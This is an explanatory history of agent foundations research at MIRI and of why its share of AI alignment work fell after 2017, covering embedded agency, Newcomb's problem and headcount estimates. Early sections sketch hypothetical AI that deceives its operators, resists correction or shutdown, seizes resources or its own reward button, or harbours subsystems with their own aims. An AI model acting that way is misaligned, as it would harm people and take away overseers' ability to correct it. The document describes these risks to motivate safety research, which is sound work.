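# Why agent foundations became a small part of AI alignment research after 2017

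## What agent foundations research is, and the alignment field around 2017

Agent foundations is the part of AI alignment research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study what agents, goals, reasoning and decisions are. Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Agent foundations developed mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers expected advanced AI to be much easier to align once people understood these concepts properly. It made up a large share of alignment research from about 2014 to 2017, when the field was very small, but only a small share by 2025, when the field was much larger.

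Alignment researchers worry that a system that plans much better than people do would, by default, have reasons to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist correction, even if it had no human vices. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an agent that someone has switched off or rewritten usually fails to reach its goal. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's technical agenda, describes an imagined system whose task is to cure cancer. It steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. Its operators wanted a cure without any of that, but this condition depended on shared human knowledge that nobody had written down. A more intelligent system would not necessarily do better, because it could work out what its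 makers wanted without wanting the same thing. People, for example, know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" when it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They saw three challenges in building one: making an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, getting it to cooperate while its designers correct the mistakes that early designs were bound to contain, and specifying goals worth pursuing.

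Most of the agenda concerns reliability. Soares and Fallenstein begin with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a simple search process can surprise its designers like this, even extensive testing can't by itself justify confidence in a system that makes plans its programmers never imagined.

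So Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal understanding as well, consisting of a precise statement of the problem the system solves and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. They proposed to start with the statement of the problem because, unlike the explanation, it can be written before the system exists.

Soares and Fallenstein hoped to give general intelligence the kind of foundation that Claude Shannon gave computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but the idea of it lets people explain what a practical shortcut approximates and why it should work. The comparison assumes that practical AI systems will approximate some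 ideal agent, as chess programs approximate Shannon's search, and in 2014 nobody could check that.

They claimed that people would struggle to align systems built from poorly understood heuristics, not that AI would stall without the theory. Such systems might well become superintelligent, they wrote, and the flawed methods of reasoning then available might be good enough to get there. The later success of AI systems that nobody fully understands was therefore not, by itself, evidence against the agenda. They chose problems that allowed immediate progress, that ordinary AI researchers were neglecting, that bore on alignment in particular, and that would be unsafe to hand over to AI systems themselves. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because plenty of people were already working on it. They admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty struck some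 readers as general AI theory, and that progress there might help people build intelligent systems of any kind.

The other two challenges got less space. The central idea in tolerating human error is corrigibility. A corrigible agent reasons as if it may be flawed, so it does not resist being corrected. In a simple version of the problem, the designer wants to give an agent preferences that make it shut down when someone presses its off switch, but give it no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Adding a penalty for deception doesn't work well, because the agent then has reason to look for manipulation that falls outside the technical definition. The difficulty in learning what to value is that many different rules can fit the same examples. If operators label many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of suffering "bad", the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things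 with happy expressions are good. The system would then have reason to build smiling animatronic dolls.

Four of the agenda's six research topics came under the heading "highly reliable agent designs": realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. People arguing about MIRI's work around 2017 therefore often called it highly reliable agent design, or HRAD.

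Logical uncertainty, the least familiar of these, is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute. Soares and Fallenstein picture a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and sends it out through one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box has ordinary uncertainty, which probability theory handles well. But even someone with the complete blueprint may be unable to say where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to trace through. Standard probability theory can't represent this second kind of uncertainty, since it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Nearly all practical reasoning involves such uncertainty, including any attempt to predict what a plan or a piece of software will do. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI mathematician,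 and four colleagues produced the institute's best-known answer to the problem, a method called logical induction for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

### The four problems of embedded agency

In late 2018 Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski reorganised these topics around embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the idea with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he could be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, is smaller than her world, can alter herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

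Marcus Hutter's AIXI provides a good mathematical theory of agents like Alexei. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It gives each environment a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the length of the program that generates it, so simpler environments count for more. But AIXI is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory that would explain Emmy as well as AIXI explains Alexei. They divided what was missing into four problems, which they warned were closely entangled.

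Decision theory studies which choice is rational given an agent's beliefs and preferences. It fails for Emmy even in a simple choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, where she cares only about money. If she knows how she works, she can predict that she will take the ten. The usual formula for what would happen if she took the five divides by the probability that she does, which is zero, so it gives no answer.

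An agent that reasons by formal proof can do worse than that. Consider a program that searches for proofs about what each choice pays, takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proved the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". It would then take the five, and the part about the ten would be true automatically, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the program can prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it follows that the sentence has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds that proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant did not expect real machines to make this mistake, but they took it as a sign that nobody could yet say, in general terms, what it means to consider an action one will not take.

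The problem of embedded world-models is how an agent can model a world that is bigger than itself and that contains the model. For example, if the builders of an unfinished road see a map of it and build so as to prove the map wrong, no map can be accurate. Size is a problem even when nothing works against the model. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, but an embedded agent can't store a complete description of even one world, so the true one is never on its list. Many of the mathematical guarantees for Bayesian learning require the true world to be on the list.

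Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds, or grows into, something smarter than itself. Demski and Garrabrant ask what it would take to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too inconsistent to count as having goals, or may want things that make sense only in a mistaken picture of the world. A helper could also make it seem to want almost anything by asking the right leading questions. A superintelligent system trying to help people might face the same problems. The delegating agent, meanwhile, has to trust something whose actions it can't predict. If it tries to ground this trust in formal proof, it runs into a paradox of self-reference that MIRI called the Löbian obstacle.

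The same trouble can arise within a single agent, where it is called the problem of subsystem alignment. A machine for building houses might hand part of the job to a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs, which could then add more and better stairs at the expense of the house. A careful designer can perhaps avoid this when assigning subtasks on purpose. It is harder to avoid when a system searches a vast space of possible programs for solutions, since the search may turn up a program with aims of its own. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this happened at least once, when evolution selected for reproduction and produced human beings, who want many other things.

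Demski and Garrabrant described their work as closer to science than to engineering. Soares and Fallenstein had presented much the same problems as worth understanding in order to align AI, while Demski and Garrabrant presented them as a mystery about how the world works. They said that in most cases they were not trying to connect a particular puzzle to a specific way AI could fail. They thought the basic concepts of agency were confused, and that developers of powerful systems would be in a bad position if they still relied on those concepts. This is a coherent reason to do the research, but it makes progress hard for an outsider to measure, because solving a puzzle may not make any system safer.

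### Newcomb's problem, with numbers

The most developed part of MIRI's decision theory deals with agents whose choices other agents can predict. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if she predicts that the player will take only that box, and leaves it empty if she predicts that the player will take both. The player chooses after she has left.

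| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best outcome. The player can no longer change what is in box B. Let p be the probability that it is full. Taking only box B is then worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, or p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the causal decision theorist takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, and so has almost certainly left box B empty.

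Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a different question. The agent should think of its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6,288 and 1,048 will show the same answer, and neither causes the other to do so. An accurate predictor similarly runs something like the player's own decision procedure in her head. If that procedure outputs "take one box", the prediction very probably matches, and if it outputs "take both", the prediction very probably matches that. So p is no longer a fixed number that the player can hold constant:

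- Taking only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The functional decision theorist takes one box. With these prizes, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for taking one box to have the higher expected payoff.

Both sides agree on the payoffs and the physics, including that a choice today can't affect whether a box was filled yesterday. They disagree about what to hold fixed when imagining a different choice. The causal theorist changes the action but holds the prediction fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows a different sum while arithmetic stays the same.

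Defenders of two-boxing reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Anyone can invent a predictor who pays people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that would not make choosing alphabetically rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor rewards players for what they choose, however they reason, and that the choice is open to everyone. They add that a causal decision theorist would gladly commit to taking one box if she got the chance beforehand. They therefore doubt that causal decision theory is the correct theory of rational choice, since following it would lead people to stop using it, though some causal decision theorists accept this inconsistency and call it rational.

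Evidential decision theory, an older rival, also recommends taking one box, because doing so would be good news about what the box contains. But it gives the wrong answer in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. There it recommends giving up smoking, because smoking would be bad news about whether one has the lesion. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because whether someone has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of their choice.

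To use the theory, an agent needs to know which things in the world depend on the output of its decision procedure. The answer is obvious for a perfect copy of the agent, but nobody had a general method for finding it when the other party was a predictor who is right most of the time, or a rival program in another language that behaves the same way in 98% of cases. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. MIRI cared about such cases because software is easy to copy and inspect, so an AI system might often face others that can predict it.

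### Who worked on alignment from 2014 to 2017

In 2014 nearly all work on AI safety took place at two organisations, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). One was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience that year. Its staff worked mostly on large-scale strategy and did limited technical research. The other was MIRI, whose technical agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which was then taking over the rest of AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, described agent foundations as the primary focus of MIRI's research up to then. For a short time, therefore, nearly all technical alignment research was agent foundations.

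Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and much of its research programme grew out of his ideas. Soares became its executive director in 2015. Garrabrant and Demski then did much of the mathematics, first on logical uncertainty and later on embedded agency.

Academics gained a source of funding in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, ran a grant competition. *Future of Life Institute grant*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, records that the $6 million available would have left several promising proposals unfunded, and that Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, planned to add its own money. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers there studied, among other things, games in which a machine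 tries to help a person while still working out what the person wants.

Companies entered the field at about the same time. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, built up a safety team during 2016, and OpenAI, announced in December 2015, and Google Brain had smaller efforts. MIRI was still the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows, but AI Impacts noted that several key researchers had already left non-profits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI.

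"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper about accidents in machine-learning systems, gave the new teams their own research agenda. Its authors were Dario Amodei and John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, and Christopher Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain (MIRI, 2016). Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and Olah were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Amodei had helped review applications in the Future of Life Institute's competition, and he later led safety research at OpenAI. Christiano joined him there in 2017 and became the main advocate of aligning AI built with roughly the methods already in use.

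The two camps overlapped at this stage. Christiano had written papers with MIRI researchers, including one in 2014 on programs that cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by reading each other's source code. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists a paper by its research associate Jan Leike with Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein of MIRI, which settled a long-standing problem in game theory about how players can learn to predict one another. It also describes work by the institute's Stuart Armstrong with Laurent Orseau on learning systems that people can interrupt repeatedly without teaching them to avoid interruption.

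Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and ran Open Philanthropy, announced in May 2016 that advanced AI would be a major priority that year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined the concern as AI that could bring about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he gave his reasons: the problem was extremely important, few people were working on it, and money could reasonably be expected to help. He was already familiar with MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy, GiveWell's staff had been talking to the institute since at least 2011, partly because GiveWell's readers kept showing an interest in it.

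Daniel Dewey, who investigated grants in this area for Open Philanthropy, knew the technical material first-hand. In 2011 he had written a paper on how an agent could learn what to value. Demski and Garrabrant draw on it for a way to avoid the known problem that an agent trained with a reward button will try to seize the button if it is clever enough. Dewey proposed instead an agent that scores each plan's expected outcome using its current estimate of what is valuable. A plan to tamper with the scoring then gets a low score, because tampering achieves nothing the agent currently values.

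## How large the share was and how far it fell

The share of agent foundations in alignment research is the amount of agent foundations work in a given year divided by the amount of all alignment research that year. Calculating it requires choosing a unit (people, money or papers) and deciding which work counts as agent foundations and which counts as alignment research. For 2022, defensible choices give shares from 3% to 31%, but all the figures indicate a large fall. By headcount, the share was probably between a quarter and a half around 2015, about 5% in 2022, and between 1% and 5% in 2025.

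Headcount is the best measure of the share, since the question is mostly about what researchers chose to work on. Paper counts favour people who write many short pieces. Funding is even harder to use, because one large grant to a company can outweigh years of salaries at a small institute.

### Where to draw the lines

The narrowest definition of agent foundations covers only work that goes by that name, mostly MIRI's programme and its direct successors. A wider definition adds three neighbouring programmes. Research on tiling agents is about how an agent can trust a modified version of itself. Research on natural abstractions is about whether very different minds end up with the same concepts. The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents out of the theory of machine learning. All three are about agents or concepts in general, so they differ from the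 first group mostly in name. The widest definition covers all alignment theory, including work on corrigibility and attempts to prove things about neural networks. It is too wide, since some of that work is about present-day networks and not about agents as such, but it gives an upper bound on the share.

The denominator is even less settled. Most headcounts cover organisations and university groups that describe their work as AI safety. But companies also employ many people to train their models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and it isn't obvious whether that is alignment research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an annual survey of research programmes, calls this work "iterative alignment" and puts it at more than 1,000 full-time equivalents. (One full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one person's full-time work or the same amount of work split among part-time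 staff.) The 2025 edition gives a figure of more than 500. Either figure is close to or above the usual estimate for the rest of the field, so including these people could cut any estimate of agent foundations' share by half or more.

Some definitions are far broader than that. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts a paper as AI safety if it is about making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few bad side effects. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes coping with malicious inputs and with data unlike the training data. A paper on getting a medical image classifier to work at a new hospital would presumably qualify. According to ETO's *AI safety*, authors in the United States contributed to 11,829 such articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.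 Under this definition, agent foundations would have been a tiny share of AI safety research in any year, including the years when it dominated the small group of people worried about superintelligent AI. Its decline since 2017 shows up only when it is measured as a share of that smaller field.

### The share of people

The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs (604 in his table) worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from his 2022 estimate of about 300. He listed 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and made what he called an intuitive guess of each one's size after checking its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and recent publications. The table lists MIRI under "agent foundations" with 10 FTEs and a closing date of 2024, the year it gave up technical research. MIRI continued as an organisation,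 and McAleese also lists it among the non-technical organisations, with 5 FTEs working on advocacy.

These figures are reasonable for 2025, but they can't simply be applied to earlier years, because McAleese gave each organisation one fixed size for every year of its existence. McAleese therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded, and 10 at MIRI in every year from 2000 to 2024.

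The effect on the early shares is large. Five entries in the table date from 2015 or before: DeepMind with 30 FTEs, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute with 10 each, the Czech company GoodAI with 5, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with 1. MIRI's share of these 56 FTEs would be 18%. But DeepMind's safety team came later, and without it the total is 26 and MIRI's share is 38%. Five more groups enter the dataset in 2016 at their 2025 sizes, including OpenAI with 15 FTEs, so the total jumps from 56 to 108 and MIRI's share halves to 9%. No comparable drop happened that year, when MIRI's seven research fellows still outnumbered every other technical group.

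A reader who had been in the field in 2015 told McAleese that at most 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure for that year was too high. His 2022 model was more realistic in this respect because it had each organisation start with one person and grow steadily to its current size. It gave fewer than 50 people for 2016, while the new model gives more than 100.

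A better estimate for about 2015 starts from the reader's figure of 30 people. If seven to ten of them were MIRI researchers, the share was 23% to 33%. But the 30 probably includes the Future of Humanity Institute's strategists. Without most of them, the technical field had a little over 20 people, and the share was between a third and a half. The share would have been higher still a year earlier, before the Future of Life Institute's grants reached universities.

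Two independent headcounts for 2022 agree fairly well. McAleese's table lists 10 FTEs at MIRI and 2 at CORAL, a small group founded in 2017 to work on the learning-theoretic agenda. Those 12 people are 4% of his total of 300, though they would be 3% of the 386 people in his newer data for 2022. The other headcount comes from *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), who spent about 75 hours surveying the field. Their group sizes add up to between 225 and 265 people, excluding two university laboratories for which they gave no number. They counted 11 research staff at MIRI and about 2 people working on selection theorems, general results about the kinds of agent that a process like evolution or training tends to produce. Those roughly 13 people are 5% to 6% of the total.

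Larsen and Lifland also list 5 to 10 people at the Center on Long-Term Risk who worked on game theory and decision theory, and about 3 at the Future of Humanity Institute who used causal models to study agents' incentives. Including them brings the share to a little under 10%.

By 2025 the organisations that McAleese classed as agent foundations were CORAL with 2 FTEs, Orthogonal with 1, and Dovetail, a group led by Alex Altair, with 5. Together they had eight people out of 604, or 1.3%.

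That figure could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out almost all independent researchers, since McAleese listed only two and put neither under agent foundations. Independents matter more in agent foundations than in other areas because so few organisations employ anyone to do this work. The 2025 edition of the annual survey names at least eight people under agent foundations but doesn't estimate how much of their time it takes. It gives 3 FTEs for the learning-theoretic agenda and a range of 1 to 10 each for tiling agents and natural abstractions. These add up to at most about 30 people, or 5% of the field, and several people appear under more than one heading.

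But McAleese probably undercounted everyone else. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed in the table. Another reader thought DeepMind's team was above 40, not 30. A third noticed that McAleese had always revised the estimates for past years upwards, and suggested that the current total might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. If the field had 900 to 1,200 people, the same eight would be less than 1% of it.

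| | Agent foundations (people) | Technical field (people) | Best guess at the share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | 7–10 | 20–30 | a third | 25–50% |
| 2022 | 12–13 | 225–300 | 5% | 3–10% |
| 2025 | 8 | 600 | 1.3% | 0.7–5% |

The agent foundations counts are so small that one correction can change the share a lot. The 2024 survey first put Altair's group at 1 to 10 FTEs, and Altair later reported that it had averaged 2 over the year. McAleese's figure of 5 for the same group in 2025 is more than half of his agent foundations total. The 2025 share could therefore easily be off by a factor of two, but no plausible correction would bring it near the 2015 share.

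### The share of papers and posts

The annual survey also gives a way to count output. For the 2025 edition, the compilers collected preprints with phrases like "AI safety" in the title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and every post on the Alignment Forum, a website where much of this research appears. They used a language model to filter more than 3,000 links, then sorted the rest by hand into several dozen research programmes. The final list has about 800 links and covers the year to the end of November 2025.

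| What counts as agent foundations | Items | Share of about 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the heading "agent foundations" | 10 | 1% |
| Also tiling agents (4), natural abstractions (10) and the learning-theoretic agenda (6) | 30 | 4% |
| Also all other theory, including corrigibility (35) | 65 | 8% |

By comparison, 44 items concern sparse coding, a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into recognisable features. Another 57 are attacks on current models to see how they fail. Each of these headings has more items than agent foundations and its three closest neighbours combined.

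The narrow share of 1% is almost the same as the share of people, which is mildly reassuring, although the two counts aren't fully independent because both depend on someone's impression of what belongs to the field. The survey also has errors. AE Studio, a company with its own safety research programme, found that the titles of all three papers listed for it were invented, apparently by a language model, although the links were correct. A critique listed in the same entry didn't exist. Three bad entries would matter much more in a list of ten than in the full list of 800, and nobody seems to have checked the agent foundations entries as carefully. The compilers also say that they mostly capture work on problems clear enough to write a paper about. This puts agent foundations at a disadvantage in the count, because much of the effort in that field goes into finding out what the problem is.

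The survey can't be used to track the share across successive editions. *Methodology*, the compilers' account of how they worked in 2025, gives about 200 links for 2023, about 300 for 2024 and about 800 for 2025, and attributes the growth partly to a more thorough search. It puts the field's real growth at around 20% a year. The compilers also redraw their categories every year. However, the 2024 edition moved MIRI's agent foundations work to its "graveyard", a list of inactive programmes, with a note that some of the researchers were continuing elsewhere.

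*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict all this. The researchers collected alignment texts written up to 2022, mainly from the Alignment Forum and a preprint server. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects were close together, and then a standard clustering method to divide the texts into five groups. They skimmed each group and named it. The group they called "alignment foundations" held 988 of the 3,201 texts, or 31% (35% excluding AI governance), at a time when about 5% of the people in the field worked on agent foundations.

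Most of this gap comes from differences in what the two figures count. The 31% covers everything written up to 2022, including the years when agent foundations was a large part of the field, while the 5% covers a single year. The cluster is also broader than agent foundations. It includes any attempt to clarify the basic concepts of alignment, which MIRI called "deconfusion", and many people outside MIRI wrote that kind of post.

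Counting texts also favours subjects that can be researched by thinking and writing alone, because a forum post counts as much as a machine-learning paper that took five people a year. In their summary of the project, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues report that most of the foundations texts were Alignment Forum posts, and that this cluster had the most unequal distribution of texts per author, with a few people writing a great deal.

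Kirchner and colleagues also suspected that they had missed some preprints, because preprints seemed, surprisingly, to become rarer in recent years of their data. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment researchers cite, ran it over a large set of AI preprints, and found that the number of alignment preprints had been growing rapidly. The count of 988 out of 3,201 comes from before this correction. Since foundations work appeared mostly on the forum, the missing preprints would mostly have belonged to other clusters, and the true share of foundations work was probably lower.

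So the 31% is compatible with a steep fall in the share of people working on agent foundations. It shows that agent foundations and related conceptual work still made up a large part of the alignment research available to read in 2022, long after becoming a small part of researchers' paid work. Someone who learned about the field from the Alignment Forum in those years could easily have overestimated how many people did this kind of research.

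The three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the middle of 2026. A language model that read the titles and abstracts classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. Of those, it classed only 27 (1.2%) as agent foundations, compared with 657 as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

Agent foundations researchers seldom submit to these conferences, so this count understates their field as much as Kirchner and colleagues' count overstates it. The conference count also understates research on AI control, which looks for ways to get safe work out of a model that might be misaligned. AI control has only 9 papers in the count, but it has 22 items in the 2025 survey and organisations of its own.

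### Whether agent foundations shrank or the field grew

Agent foundations could have become a smaller share of alignment research because researchers gave it up, or because they carried on while newer kinds of alignment research grew.

Between 2015 and 2025, the share fell mostly because the field grew. If 10 of 30 alignment researchers worked on agent foundations in 2015 and 8 of 604 did in 2025, the share fell by a factor of 25. The field grew by a factor of 20, while the number of people in agent foundations fell by a factor of only 1.25. If MIRI had kept all ten of its researchers and nobody else had ever taken up the subject, the share in 2025 would still have been below 2%. Keeping it at a third would have required about 200 people working on agent foundations.

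The period divides at about 2022. Up to then agent foundations didn't shrink at all, and probably grew slightly, from between seven and ten people to twelve or thirteen. Its share fell from about a third to about 5% purely because the field grew. After 2022 both effects matter. The field doubled, and on McAleese's figures the number of people in agent foundations organisations dropped from 12 to 8, because MIRI's ten FTEs disappeared and the newer groups only partly made up for them. (Dovetail dates from 2022 but was still tiny then.)

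It is much less certain that the number of agent foundations researchers fell. Some of MIRI's researchers continued on their own, and a count of organisations leaves them out. The wider definition gives between 13 and 26 people in 2022 and between 8 and about 30 in 2025, so there may have been no decline.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field based on 323 dated events, suggests a clearer decline. Its "foundations and strategy" category, which combines agent foundations with forecasting, value learning and broad thinking about humanity's future, makes up 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% of those from 2024 to 2026. But the 67% is only six events out of nine. The author also warns that the number of events reflects how thoroughly each period was searched, and that a line of research can vanish from the list while people are still publishing on it. These percentages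 again show a falling share, but they are weak evidence of whether the amount of work fell.

The growth of the denominator, by contrast, is beyond doubt, and it is even faster in papers than in people:

- McAleese's headcount doubled between 2022 and 2025.
- Safety preprints rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, which counts each paper once.
- Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 31 in 2021 and 744 in 2025. They made up 0.3% of all accepted papers in 2019 and 6.1% in 2025.

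The number of papers grew faster than the number of researchers partly because McAleese's method misses the researchers behind much of the new work. In 2019, five of the nine conference papers on safety had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The rest of the 2026 papers came mostly from university and company researchers who don't formally belong to the alignment community and had probably never been candidates for a job at MIRI. If these researchers count as part of the field, the 2025 share of agent foundations is well below 1%.

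Growth elsewhere doesn't fully explain the fall, however. The field gained roughly 570 people between 2015 and 2025, and hardly any of them went into agent foundations. If even one in ten had, the subject would have had more than 60 researchers in 2025, several times as many as it ever had at MIRI. The main question is therefore why so few new people joined, and a smaller one is why a handful of existing researchers stopped.

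## MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private. Since MIRI employed most of the people working on agent foundations, this may partly explain why so few newcomers took up the subject. MIRI's case for the policy depended on its unusual view that research should produce what it called deconfusion.

### Deconfusion

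MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) defines deconfusion as getting to the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares's main example is infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which would leave 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had worked out since 1700. Cantor counted two collections as equal in size if their members could be paired one to one. By this definition, adding eight items to an endless list doesn't change its size, and "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer. Soares didn't need Cantor's talent to understand these concepts, because others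 had already developed them.

Soares describes how Michael Faraday discovered a great deal about electricity and magnetism by following intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in three lines of mathematics. Soares thought that most of MIRI's research in 2018 was, at best, like Faraday's notes.

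One confusion Soares wanted to resolve concerns programs like AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Nobody needs to worry that AlphaGo will take over the world, even on an enormous computer, partly because it reasons only about a Go board. Some alignment problems seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. It can't mean that the system considers the true physical universe as a possibility, since people reasoned well about the world long before they knew that equations describe it. Soares could not explain why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits counts as a small model of reality while a chessboard doesn't. He concluded that nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely.

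On this view, a result can be valuable even if nobody uses it. Soares did not expect machine-learning researchers to use logical induction, but he was pleased with it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He also complained that no AI journal or conference wanted papers of the form "we used to be confused about this and now we are a little less so", partly because a good answer tends to sound obvious once stated. MIRI's work was therefore hard to judge from outside even when MIRI published it, since the researchers were in the best position to know whether their own thinking had become clearer.

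### The research directions begun in 2017

In 2017 MIRI started a new programme based on ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their internal numbers to reduce errors in their output. Gradient descent works on a very wide range of problems, but it produces networks that nobody designed and that people struggle to understand. Soares wanted an equally general optimisation method that would produce systems people could understand and align from the start. He did not expect it to compete with existing methods on speed or cost, or to handle tasks such as sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

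MIRI also hoped to build parts of a thinking system in a form people could understand, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI. It planned experiments on alignment problems deeper than those researchers had already put into software.

Much of the new work was programming, often in Haskell, a language that suits people who want to reason about software mathematically. Haskell has strict types, so it rejects a program before running it if, for example, the program would pass a number to a function that needs a list. This let MIRI's researchers quickly check their code for type errors.

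Soares thought this programme could absorb many more people than the old one. Only an unusual kind of mathematician could speed up the work on agent foundations, but he believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new directions. Applicants needed to be roughly as capable as a very good Google programmer, but they didn't need a doctorate or research experience. According to MIRI's review of 2018, the institute aimed to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. It hired three in 2018, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and ran eight workshops to introduce computer scientists to AI risk. By December 2019 it had added eight people in two years, and a ninth was about to join, which would bring the research team to 20.

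Soares called the new directions closely connected to agent foundations, and said that people who weren't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't like the new work either. So it is fair to treat it as part of the same tradition, although it involved much more programming.

MIRI continued its work on embedded agency at the same time and published some of it. Garrabrant, who led that work, had predicted how much progress MIRI's public output would show in 2018, on a scale where 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest. He later scored the results on the same scale.

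| Area | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

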